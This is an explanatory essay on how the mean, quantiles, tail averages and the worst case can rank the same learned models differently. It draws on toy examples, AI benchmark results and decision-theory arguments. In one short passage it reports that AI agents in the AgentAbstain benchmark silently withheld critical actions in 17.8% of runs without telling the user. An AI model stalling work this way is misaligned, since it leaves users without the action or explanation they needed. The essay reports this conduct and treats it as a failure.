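# Choosing between the average, quantiles and the worst case when measuring learned systems

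## How one set of errors yields different verdicts

A learned model, such as a spam filter, weather forecaster or chatbot, is a computer program that gets its behaviour from data instead of from hand-written rules. Its errors vary in size. A temperature forecast, for example, may miss by half a degree on most days and by fifteen on one. Someone who has to compare two models, or decide whether one of them is fit for use, must summarise many errors in a few numbers, and usually in one. The average is the common choice, but the median, the average of the worst few per cent and the single worst case can rank the same models differently.

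A *loss* is a number that states how bad a model's output is on one case, with larger numbers for worse outputs. For a temperature forecast, it might be the size of the error in degrees. For a program that sorts photographs, it is often 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The *loss distribution* describes what share of cases have each loss. A *summary measure*, or simply a measure, is a rule that turns a loss distribution into one number. Researchers also call it a learning criterion or a risk measure. *Off-sample performance* is performance on cases that played no part in training. This is the performance that matters when a model is used, since a model can do well on its training cases by memorising them.

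Holland (2021), in *Designing off-sample performance metrics*, put these pieces into a general formulation, and in 2023 Holland and Tanabe, in *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk*, extended it. It starts with a set of candidate models and a loss function, which assigns a loss to each candidate on each data point. A learning algorithm looks at training data and picks a candidate, h. Then a new data point arrives. The loss of h on that point is random, because nobody knows in advance which point it will be, and a measure C turns the distribution of this random loss into a number, C(h). The last ingredient is a set D of values that count as good enough, which Holland and Tanabe call the desirability set. The algorithm does its job if

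P{C(h) ∈ D} ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is a small allowance for an unlucky draw of training data. The usual theory of machine learning is one special case. There C is the mean, and "good enough" means within a small margin of the lowest mean that any candidate can reach. Nothing in the formulation forces either choice, and Holland makes the design of the measure a step of its own, after the choice of loss and before the design of the algorithm.

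### Three models and a hundred cases

Suppose we test three models on the same 100 cases. Model A has a loss of 0 on 90 cases and a loss of 10 on the other ten. Model B has a loss of 2 on every case. Model C has a loss of 1 on 99 cases and a loss of 40 on the remaining one.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.39 | A |
| Median | 0 | 2 | 1 | A |
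| 95% quantile | 10 | 2 | 1 | C |
| Average of the worst 10% | 10 | 2 | 4.9 | B |
| Worst case | 10 | 2 | 40 | B |

The 95% quantile is the smallest loss level that at least 95% of the cases do not exceed. For A that level is 10, because only 90 cases have a loss of 0. For C it is 1, and would still be 1 if the single bad case had a loss of 4,000. The median is the 50% quantile. The fourth row is a *tail average*, also called CVaR (conditional value-at-risk). *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) describes estimating it by sorting the losses and averaging the largest. For C, these are nine losses of 1 and one of 40.

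A is best on the mean and the median, C on the 95% quantile, and B on the tail average and the worst case. The order below first place also changes, with C a clear second on the tail average but last by a wide margin on the worst case.

Choosing the tail average as the measure does not determine which model ranks best, because the ranking also depends on how many of the worst cases one chooses to average. B has the lowest tail average over the worst 38 cases or fewer, C over the worst 40 to 60, and A over the worst 62 up to all 100, where the tail average equals the mean.

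None of these numbers depends on who bears the losses. Suppose the 100 cases are 100 people, and all the large losses of A and C fall in one group of 20. The *worst-group loss* is the highest average loss in any group. In this group, A has ten losses of 10 and ten of 0, an average of 5. C has nineteen losses of 1 and one of 40, an average of 2.95. B averages 2, so it is best. Now spread A's ten large losses evenly over five groups of 20. Every group then averages 1 under A, which makes A best, although the table has not changed. C's worst-group loss is 2.95 however the people are divided into groups of 20, because one group always contains its loss of 40.

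The example exaggerates how often measures disagree. If one model's losses, sorted from smallest to largest, are never above another's at the same place in the list, then the mean, the quantiles, the tail average and the worst case cannot favour the model with the higher list. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022), a survey, makes the general point that when one distribution dominates another, finding the "right" measure becomes less critical. The measures disagree here because the sorted lists of A, B and C cross.

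Real models change order less than that. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) had three language models judge the social harm in 11 models' answers to 901 sensitive prompts. Two of the judges were also among the 11 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a lower mean harm score than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463), but Gemini 1.5 Pro had the lower average over the worst 5% of prompts (3.499 against 3.782). This was the only reversal among the 55 pairs of models. Abhishek and colleagues caution that when they resample the prompts, they cannot distinguish some closely ranked models.

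### The loss, the measure and the threshold

Two people who seem to disagree about the measure may disagree about the loss for a single case, or about the threshold that counts as good enough. *Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning* (2022) uses separate terms for the loss and the measure. An "individual loss" scores a single item, and an "aggregator", such as the average or the maximum, combines the scores.

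Changing the loss can change which model is best, even if the measure is always the average. If the new loss is 1 when the old loss exceeds some cut-off and 0 otherwise, its average is the share of cases that fail. With the cut-off at 0, A is best because it fails on 10% of cases, while B and C fail on all of them. With the cut-off at 1, C is best, failing on 1% of cases compared with 10% for A and 100% for B. With the cut-off at 5, B is best, with no failures compared with 10% for A and 1% for C.

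The choice of score can also change which model leads a real leaderboard. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 factual questions and allowed them to decline to answer. Grok 4 and GPT-5 led with 39% correct, ahead of Claude 4.1 Opus with 36%. The benchmark's index adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. On that index, which runs from −100 to 100, Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 had answered about half of all the questions wrongly, and the penalties far outweighed its three-point lead in accuracy. Both scores are averages over the same answers. The size of the penalty is also debatable. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would score 0 and take fourth place.

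*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews influential benchmarks because, under right-or-wrong grading, a blank and a wrong answer get the same score, so a guess can only help. *AgentAbstain* (2026) provides a narrower case. It tests whether AI agents (models that act through software tools) hold back when they should. In 17.8% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent withheld every critical action but told the user nothing. The benchmark scores these runs as failures because a silent stall leaves the user with nothing to act on. Giving them half credit hardly alters the ranking of 17 models. The rank correlation with the original order is 0.958, where 1 would mean no change. Full credit changes the ranking a fair amount, lowering the correlation to 0.809.

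The threshold is applied after the measure is computed. If the mean loss may not exceed 1.5, A and C pass. If the limit is 2, B passes too. Abhishek and colleagues recommend using their tail average this way, to exclude models above a stated tolerance rather than to rank them all. On their figures, two of the 11 models pass at a tolerance of 3.6 and five pass at a tolerance of 4.

A cut-off that applies to single attempts is part of the loss, not a threshold in this sense. *Claw-Eval* (2026), another benchmark for agents, gives each attempt a graded score and uses such a cut-off, counting scores of 0.75 or above as passes. Moving the cut-off to 0.70 or 0.80 leaves the ranking by repeated success mostly intact (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.89 or more), while moving it to 0.90 lowers the correlation to 0.74.

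The choice of loss can also make the choice of measure irrelevant. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (Holland, 2024) shows that with a right-or-wrong loss, the model with the lowest error rate is also best, or ties for best, on every quantile and every tail average. This is because the share of 1s describes the whole distribution when losses can only be 0 or 1. In the example with the cut-off at 1, C fails on 1% of cases, and no measure in the table ranks another model above it, though all three tie on the worst case. Choosing between the mean and a tail average therefore matters only when losses can take more than two values. This does not extend to comparisons between groups, since even right-or-wrong failures can be concentrated among a few people.

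### What there is to combine

The examples so far have mostly combined results from single cases. The choice between the average, a quantile and the worst case also arises when combining results across groups of people, repeated runs, whole populations or benchmark tasks, and a single published score may involve several such choices, one nested inside another.

When the data is split into groups, one averages the losses within each group and then chooses how to reduce those averages to a single number. Weighting them by group size gives the overall mean, and taking the highest gives the worst-group loss. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* warns that using the ordinary expectation may leave performance highly uneven across subgroups, and describes work that makes performance more even by replacing the expectation with another measure.

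Repeated runs matter because a language model can succeed at a task once and fail at the same task the next time. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave agents 507 office tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, and ran each task 20 times. From such runs one can report the average success rate, the share of tasks the agent completes at least once (best of 20), or the share it completes every time (worst of 20). Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have similar averages, 66.50% and 65.36%, but Claude Opus 5 completes 47.53% of tasks every time and GPT-5.4 only 30.62%. Kimi-K3 has the highest share of tasks completed at least once, 93.89%, but completes only 17.60% every time. GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on the average and second on the share completed every time. A user who can easily check the result and try again has reason to look at the best-of-20 figure, but a company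 that lets the agent change customers' records unattended has no such reason.

Li and colleagues also report success rates for five domains, each a different type of business. Claude Opus 5, first overall, drops to 49.95% on travel bookings. GPT-5.6-sol, third overall at 61.91%, scores at least 57.52% in every domain, so a buyer who judged each model by its weakest domain would prefer it to every other model in the comparison. The standard errors are about four points per domain, which is too large to be sure of that ranking.

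A *population* here is the source of the cases, such as one hospital's patients or one year's applicants. A model may be used on a different population from the one that supplied its training data. Holland and Tanabe account for this with a measure that takes the highest value over a set of possible data distributions. That value can be the mean or any other measure, so one choice summarises the errors within each distribution and another, the worst case, is applied across them. When the inner measure is the mean and a developer trains a model to minimise the result, the method is called *distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO). The set must be limited, because the training data hold no information about how to do well on populations unrelated to them.

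Most readers of AI news encounter this question when scores are combined across benchmark tasks, usually without noticing. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) describes the arithmetic mean as the default for many prominent collections of tests, including GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU, despite long-standing complaints that outliers sway it and that points on different tests may not be comparable. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) borrows the phrase "unspoken utilitarian principles" to describe this habit and treats the problem as one of voting. Metrics such as accuracy, fairness and efficiency act as voters that rank the models within each dataset, and a further step combines the rankings across datasets.

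Here too, the choice sometimes makes little difference. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how well models handle long inputs, combines three category scores by the harmonic mean, which pulls down the score of a model with one very weak category. Switching to the arithmetic or geometric mean moved none of the 26 models by more than three places. All three rules are kinds of mean, though, so this result is only weak evidence of how the ranking would change under the median or the weakest category.

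*SHARP* produces one number in three steps, each of which involves a decision about how to combine results. It merges the verdicts of three judges with a formula that falls between the mean and the maximum, merges four kinds of harm into one score with another formula, and then averages over the worst 5% of prompts. Someone who disputes only the 5% leaves the first two decisions unquestioned.

### Judging a model and training one

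A measure that works well for judging a finished model may work poorly for training a new one. Judging requires only the losses on test cases, which are sorted and then counted or averaged. During training, an algorithm must work out which small change to the model would lower the measure, but small changes often leave the median where it was. Even halving all ten of model A's large losses would leave its median at 0. Holland and Tanabe find quantiles easy to compute but difficult to minimise directly, and "perhaps best suited as evaluation metrics", alongside a more convenient objective for training.

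For convenience, developers usually train a model to minimise its average loss on the training data, which is called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). They can still reject the resulting model because of its worst-group loss, or train for the tail average and publish the mean. The loss itself may also differ between training and evaluation. Right-or-wrong scoring is as hard to train on as the median, because a slight improvement in the model usually leaves every predicted label unchanged, so developers substitute a smoother loss. Holland (2024) notes that the model with the best tail average on the substitute loss may not have the best tail average on the original one.

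Some projects use the same measure for both evaluation and training. Li and colleagues used the pass-or-fail verdict from their office tasks as the training reward for an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, and its average success rate rose from 51.70% to 60.78%.

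## The case for the average

A model's average loss multiplied by the number of cases gives its total loss, so a company that pays for each error in proportion to the error's size needs only those two numbers to work out its bill. In the hundred-case example, models A, B and C have total losses of 100, 200 and 139, which cannot be calculated from their medians or worst cases. Anyone who has the average and case count for each of two departments can also calculate the average for both together, but the two medians do not determine the joint median.

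The long-run argument extends this arithmetic to future cases. It rests on the law of large numbers, by which the average loss over many independent draws from the same source is very likely to be close to the expected loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets out a version of the argument from the mathematician William Feller. The number of cases needed depends on the losses. Suppose each new case gives model A a 10% chance of a loss of 10 and otherwise 0, and gives model C a 1% chance of a loss of 40 and otherwise 1. If their bad cases fall independently, C has the lower total loss in about one in five batches of 100 cases, although its expected loss is higher. Over 10,000 cases C almost never has the lower total, because A's expected advantage of 3,900 is about eight times the standard deviation of the difference.

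The same encyclopedia entry gives three objections to the long-run argument. People make many decisions only once, such as whom to marry. Repeated trials may not be independent, in their probabilities or in their value. And the law of large numbers makes a result near the average highly probable but not certain. Learned models usually make many decisions, as when a spam filter sorts thousands of messages a day, but their errors are often not independent. A weather model that misjudges a storm misjudges it for every town in the storm's path, so an average over 10,000 forecasts may be no more reliable than one over a few dozen independent forecasts. The harm from losses may also depend on their timing. An insurer that could absorb a hundred claims over a year may go under if they all arrive in one week. The long-run argument is strongest when one party bears many modest, separate losses and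 can pay them, but it gives little reason to rely on the average to a patient whom the model will diagnose only once.

### Why outcomes need a scale

Averaging makes sense only if the numbers measure how good or bad the outcomes are. The St Petersburg game, an eighteenth-century puzzle, shows how averaging can fail when they don't. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and receives 2^K ducats, where K is the number of tosses. The expected payout is 2 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 + 8 × 1/8 and so on. Every term equals 1, so the sum is infinite. Anyone who valued gambles by their average payout would give everything they owned to play once, even though half of all games pay only two ducats.

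Daniel Bernoulli's solution was to average the logarithm of the payout. The expected number of tosses is two, so the average logarithm is the logarithm of 2², and the game is worth four ducats if we ignore the player's other wealth. The logarithm reflects the idea that each extra ducat matters less to a richer person. In Bernoulli's example, a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, while a pauper should not. Economists call the rescaled value of an outcome its *utility*.

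The logarithm solves the problem for this game but not in general. As Holland and Tanabe recount, Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that for any utility function without an upper limit, some payouts make the expected utility infinite. Similarly, if the losses of learned models have no upper limit and the largest are not rare enough, every candidate model may have an infinite average loss, so the average cannot be used to rank them. Even a finite average can be hard to estimate from a sample.

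Expected utility depends on how much better one outcome is than another, not just on their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an umbrella and a 60% chance of rain. If getting wet is worth 0, staying dry with an umbrella 5, and staying dry without one 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the values are instead 2, 4 and 8, the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4. Whoever assigns losses to a model's errors likewise has to decide how much worse one error is than another, and the average loss depends on that decision.

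### What the independence axiom does

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a reason for averaging utilities that applies even to a choice made only once. They considered a person who ranks lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. If the rankings obey a few axioms, each outcome can be given a utility such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

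Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list four axioms in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (2025). Completeness requires that the person can compare any two options. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no probability can offset them. Independence requires that if one option is better than another, mixing the same chance of a third option into both does not change which is better. The idea is that if you get to choose only when a coin lands heads, what you would receive on tails should not affect your choice.

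The average follows from independence. Suppose someone likes bananas most and coconuts least. Define the utility of a strawberry as the probability s at which this person is indifferent between a strawberry and a ticket that yields a banana with probability s and otherwise a coconut. Define the utility a of an apple the same way. Now suppose the person is offered an even chance of a strawberry or an apple. Independence allows us to replace each fruit with its equivalent ticket without changing the value of the offer. The offer then yields a banana with probability 0.5s + 0.5a and otherwise a coconut, so its utility is the average of s and a.

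The axiom also matters for comparing models. Suppose we add to the hundred cases 900 easy ones on which A, B and C all have a loss of 0. The mean still ranks A first, C second and B last. The average of the worst 10% now covers 100 of the 1,000 cases and is 1.0 for A, 1.39 for C and 2.0 for B. This ranks the models in the same order as the mean, whereas the tail average on the original hundred ranked them in reverse. Benchmark designers could therefore reverse a ranking by tail average by adding questions that every model answers perfectly. A defender of the mean sees this as a defect. Someone who cares about the worst tenth can answer that the extra cases changed which cases belong to that tenth, so the ranking ought to change. They disagree about independence itself. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility,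 lists aversion to risk among the four major challenges to the theory.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but a developer seldom knows how often each kind of case will turn up after release. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive probabilities, as well as utilities, from preferences. On his definition, a person thinks rain more likely than snow if they would rather have a prize depend on rain than on snow. If a person's preferences satisfy suitable axioms, they act as if they held exactly one set of probabilities and maximised expected utility under it. This result requires demanding assumptions about the available options. One is that for every outcome, some act produces it whatever happens. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this includes an act that brings total bliss for everyone even if a meteor wipes out humanity.

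These theorems don't fully justify using the average, even for someone who accepts every axiom. The axioms imply that a chooser should average utility over the possible outcomes. If the outcome is one new case, this means averaging the loss over the cases that might arrive. But if the outcome is a million cases, it consists of a million losses, and the axioms allow a utility that depends only on the largest. Adding up losses across cases, and across the people they involve, requires a further argument.

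### An equal chance of being anyone

The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for the average in 1953. Suppose the hundred cases are a hundred people, and someone must choose a model without knowing which of them they will be. Each model is then a lottery over its hundred losses. If the losses are losses of utility and the chooser maximises expected utility, they will pick A, which has the lowest average loss. Harsanyi held that a moral judgement is the preference a person would have in this position. William Vickrey had sketched the same idea for incomes in 1945, but Harsanyi's chooser takes on the other person's tastes as well as their circumstances. The resulting rule is to maximise average utility. Harsanyi (2008) explains in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that this agrees with maximising total utility whenever the number of people is fixed.

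Harsanyi's other main argument, from 1955, needs no imaginary chooser. It assumes that both individual and moral evaluations obey the expected utility axioms, and that if two prospects are equally good for each person, they are equally good overall. Imagine that a model may fail Ann, Bob, both or neither. Under one plan a coin toss decides whether it serves both of them or fails both. Under another, the toss decides which of the two it serves. Ann has an even chance of good service under either plan, and so does Bob, so the plans are equally good. Write V for the moral value of an outcome. Then

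½V(both served) + ½V(neither) = ½V(only Ann) + ½V(only Bob).

If V(neither) is 0, the value of serving both equals the value of serving Ann plus the value of serving Bob, so moral value is a sum. Anyone who thinks it matters whether people share a fate has to reject one of the premises, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite philosophers and economists who reject each of them.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept the economist Amartya Sen's objection that the utilities summed in Harsanyi's theorem need not be amounts of well-being. If utility is the square root of well-being, two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5, while two people with 10 and 0 have about 3.2. Total well-being is the same in both cases, but summing utilities favours the one in which the worse-off person has more. To get from the theorem to plain totals of well-being, one must also hold that people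 should be neutral about risks to their own well-being, and so willing to stake all of it on an even chance of doubling it, which few people are. *Expected utility* (2002) recounts that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves denied that the numerical form of their utilities had any moral significance.

The equal chance is another weak point. Harsanyi wrote in 1955, in a passage reproduced in *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, that the average follows "without any additional ethical postulates". Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, counts three assumptions beyond the expected utility axioms, including that different impartial observers would compare people's positions in the same way. Mongin also separates the step from impartiality to ignorance of one's place from the step from ignorance to equal probabilities. He finds the second step especially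 easy to attack, because not knowing who one will be is different from knowing that all the chances are equal. If observers may hold different probabilities, each arrives at their own weighted average. Defining impartiality to include equal chances avoids this, but then equal weight for each person is an assumption rather than a result. The philosopher John Rawls gave a similar chooser no probabilities and arrived at a rule that favours the worst off, which Harsanyi attacked.

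Averaging across people also assumes that a loss of 10 to one person is five times as bad as a loss of 2 to another. Harsanyi defends such comparisons against sceptics by arguing that everyone makes them, for instance when deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. He adds that a judgement can be mistaken and still be meaningful. Benchmarks that score every wrong answer as 1 also rely on such a comparison, usually without discussion, because they treat each error as equally bad for whoever receives it.

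### From statistics to machine learning

Machine learning inherited the average from statistics. In 1939 Abraham Wald began to treat statistical inference as decision-making. Because some errors matter more than others, he introduced a "weight function", the ancestor of today's loss function. He judged procedures by their expected loss, which he called the risk.

In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis studied programs that sort items into two classes, counting each answer as either right or wrong. They worked out when the error rate on training data is close to the error rate on new data, or true error rate, for all candidate programs at once. If the two rates differ by at most ε for every candidate, the candidate with the lowest training error has a true error rate within 2ε of the best available. This is because its true rate is at most ε above its training rate, which is no higher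 than the best candidate's training rate, which is at most ε above the best candidate's true rate. In 1984 Leslie Valiant introduced a closely related requirement to computer scientists and asked how much computation it takes to satisfy it. In 1992 David Haussler extended the theory to losses of many sizes and kept expected loss as the main measure.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis lost nothing by studying only the mean, because other measures add no information when each prediction is simply right or wrong. Haussler's later use of graded losses made the mean one option among many, but it remained the standard choice. Holland and Tanabe, who recount this history, conclude that apart from technical convenience and historical precedent, there is in principle no reason to stop at the mean. Their own account supports the mean more than this conclusion suggests, since it includes von Neumann and Morgenstern's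 axioms, which amount to more than precedent.

The convenience is real all the same. Empirical risk minimisation seeks the model h that minimises

(1/n) × [ℓ(h; z₁) + … + ℓ(h; zₙ)],

where ℓ(h; zᵢ) is the loss of h on the i-th training case. To improve h, an algorithm computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the model raises this quantity fastest, and moves the opposite way. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so each case contributes its own term. The algorithm can therefore draw a small random batch of cases and average their gradients. The result is noisy but unbiased, meaning that over all possible batches it averages out to the gradient for the full data. A developer can train on a billion cases while processing a few hundred at each step.

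Model C shows why this fails for the maximum. If random batches of ten are drawn from its hundred cases, nine batches in ten don't include the loss of 40 and have a mean of 1, and the rest have a mean of 4.9. The batch means average 1.39, which is C's mean. The batch maxima average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 40 = 4.9, far below the true maximum of 40. Training for the worst case with small batches would therefore mostly mean training on ordinary cases. This is a good reason to train with averages, but it has no bearing on which finished model is best.

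### Writing severity into the loss

The mean ranks A first even though A fails badly on ten cases in a hundred. Defenders of the average usually reply that if a loss of 10 is more than five times as bad as a loss of 2, the loss numbers are wrong and should be corrected, then averaged again. Squaring every loss gives averages of 10 for A, 4 for B and 16.99 for C, so B comes first. Raising the losses to any power above about 1.43 also puts B first.

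This is a strong reply, and it answers much loose criticism of averages. It also forces people to be open about trade-offs. On the original scale, one loss of 40 counts as much as 20 losses of 2, and on the squared scale it counts as much as 400 of them. Someone who proposes squaring has to defend that ratio to the people affected. A tail average also implies such ratios, but they change with the fraction α and with the rest of the cases, and they are harder to see.

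Holland and Tanabe leave open the question of when a problem posed with another measure can be restated as an ordinary average of a different loss. No such loss exists for some preferences, including some that depend on how a case ranks among the others. By the average of the worst 10%, B beats A on the hundred original cases, but A beats B once the 900 easy cases are added. If some rescaled loss g reproduced these preferences, its total over the original cases would be lower for B than for A. Each easy case adds the same amount, g(0), to both totals, so B would still be ahead on all the cases, which contradicts the tail average. A loss with a threshold that moved with the model's other results could avoid this contradiction, but the loss on a case would then depend on the results in other cases.

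An average of per-case losses also cannot capture some preferences about how groups fare. Suppose two groups are of equal size and every output is either right or wrong. Model D never fails the first group and fails 40% of the second. Model E does the reverse. Model F fails 30% of each, so someone who judges by the worst-off group prefers F. A per-case loss can give failures in the two groups different weights, v and w. The average loss is then proportional to 40w for D, 40v for E and 30(v + w) for F. The smaller of 40w and 40v is at most 20(v + w), so either D or E has a lower average loss than F whatever the weights. Fixed weights can favour a group chosen in advance, but not whichever group turns out to be worse off.

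### When different people bear the losses

In this example F has the lowest worst-group loss, but it fails 30% of people overall, while D and E fail 20%. Harsanyi's chooser, who has an equal chance of being anyone, would reject F. Those who prefer F can object that D's good record with the first group does nothing for the people it fails in the second. Philosophers call this objection the separateness of persons. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* starts with a visit to the dentist, which is prudent because the person who suffers now avoids greater harm later. Utilitarians extend that reasoning across lives and accept a harm to one person if it prevents a greater harm to another, but then the person harmed is not the one who benefits. Rawls complained that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

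*sacrifice and separate persons* (2005) sets Robert Nozick's version of the objection beside an answer from the philosopher R. M. Hare, who held that equal concern for people means giving equal weight to their interests. On this view, we respect each person by counting their interests as a prudent person counts his or her own present and future interests. The utilitarian can add that the people F fails and D would have served are separate persons too, and that they outnumber the people F spares. For every hundred people in each group, F fails 30 in the first whom D would have served, and spares ten in the second whom D would have failed.

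Making the loss function account for severity does not settle this dispute. Prioritarians believe that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but they still add the weighted benefits together, much as a developer adds squared losses. *Prioritarianism and the separateness of persons* argues that their view fails in much the same way as utilitarianism, because it ignores both whether a burden benefits the person who bears it and the competing claims of different people. If that is right, no choice of weights will satisfy someone who rejects offsetting one person's loss with another's gain. The objection does not apply when a single party bears all the losses, as when errors in a retailer's sales forecasts harm only the retailer.

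## The case for medians and quantiles

The St Petersburg game has an infinite average payout but a median payout of two ducats, and the median is a better guide to how a single game will probably go. The same is true of learned models with a few enormous losses. If model C's one bad case had a loss of 4,000 instead of 40, its mean would rise from 1.39 to 40.99, far from its loss on any of the hundred cases. Its median would still be 1, which is its loss on the other 99 cases.

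One argument for the median is that it describes the typical result when a few extreme values dominate the average. The argument for high quantiles is that people can read them as promises. A customer who has never heard of a loss distribution can still understand "95% of cases do at least this well."

### When a few results dominate the average

How much weight an extreme value deserves depends on where it came from. If C's loss of 4,000 is a typing error in the test data, a mean that includes it is wrong. If the loss is real, the median leaves out a loss that someone has to bear. A *trimmed mean* is a compromise that discards a fixed share of the lowest and highest values and averages the rest. Trimming can still be a way to estimate the true average. Holland and Tanabe point out that when we know only that the variance is finite, the sample mean is a much less dependable estimate at high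 confidence than more robust alternatives.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards, such as points in a video game. Researchers compare methods on dozens of Atari games, rescaling the scores so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) shows how much a single game can raise the mean. Two methods, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, scored above 50 on the game James Bond. Over 55 games, that one result adds more than 0.9 to a method's mean, nearly as much as matching an average human on every game would.

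The median over games has the opposite fault, since a method can score 0 on almost half the games without changing its median. It is also unstable, because training is partly random and runs take so much computation that most papers report only three to ten. Agarwal and colleagues trained five methods 100 times on each of 26 games, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs to see how much a published median might vary by chance. They concluded that a reliable median takes about 50 to 100 runs. Medians from few runs are also biased. For a method called SPR, the expected median differs by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100, which is more than a third of its 0.08 lead over a rival.

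Their alternative is the *interquartile mean*, which pools the scores from every game and run, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With ten runs on each of 26 games, it averages the middle 130 of 260 scores. A single extreme result hardly affects it, but zeros on nearly half the games pull it down sharply. It also varies less than the median, so detecting a given improvement takes far fewer runs.

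The reanalysis weakened several published comparisons:

- Published medians put a method called OTR ahead of another, DER, but DER may in fact be better.
- CURL had also appeared to beat DER. Its developers had used a scoring protocol based on maximum scores, and under the same protocol DER scored far above CURL.
- M-IQN's claimed lead over Rainbow, another Atari method, fell within widely overlapping margins of error.
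- On Procgen, a set of 16 games, a number of claimed improvements had only a 50–70% chance of showing up on a randomly chosen game.

Most of these corrections came from reporting uncertainty and scoring all methods the same way, rather than from the interquartile mean, and would have been needed with any measure. The interquartile mean discards the worst quarter of a method's results. When Agarwal and colleagues instead measured how far each method fell short of human scores, the ranking changed, and recent methods seemed to do worse on the games where they were below human level. They call the choice of the best aggregate measure an open question.

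### A promise at a stated level

Model C's 95% quantile is 1, so at least 95% of the test cases had a loss of 1 or less. This information, unlike the long-run argument for the average, is useful even to a patient whom the model will diagnose only once, provided the patient resembles the people in the test.

Ranking models by a quantile also requires less agreement about the losses, because it depends only on the order of the errors. Squaring every loss moved B from last to first on the mean, but it doesn't change the rankings by the median or the 95% quantile. Nor does any other rescaling that keeps worse outcomes above better ones. Doctors who agree on which diagnostic errors are worse, but not on how much worse, can still agree on which model has the better 95% quantile.

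They do have to agree on which quantile to use. Model A's 90% quantile is the best of the three models at 0, but its 91% quantile is the worst at 10.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, publishes a measure that shows how much the level can matter in practice. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it should succeed four times in five. METR gives each agent some 230 tasks, mostly in software, several times each. It then fits a curve for the probability p of success on a task that takes a human expert time t:

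p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and it alone determines the ratio between the two horizons. Both horizons are quantiles of a fitted curve, not of a list of losses. If each attempt had a maximum task length up to which it would succeed, the 50% horizon would be the median of those lengths.

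Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives both figures from METR's data file as it stood on 6 October 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
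| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

At a 50% success rate, Claude Opus 4.6 has almost twice the time horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but at 80% it has a shorter one. The margins of error overlap at both levels, so neither ranking is certain. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. It reports no 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the fitted curves to 99% would give about 20 seconds for Opus 4.6 and three minutes for Gemini.

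Newer models can complete longer tasks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, but the headline gives no success rate. If the week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the ratios in the table would put the 80% horizon between four and nine hours. The 80% horizon is more relevant to someone who plans to hand over work without checking it, although one in five tasks of that length would still fail.

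The percentage is also easy to misread. A 50% horizon of two hours could mean that the agent always completes half of all two-hour tasks and always fails the other half, or that it has an even chance on each. METR says the results are a mix of the two. GPT-5's 50% horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% figure may therefore be a poor guide to how often the agent will succeed at one particular task that someone repeats every day.

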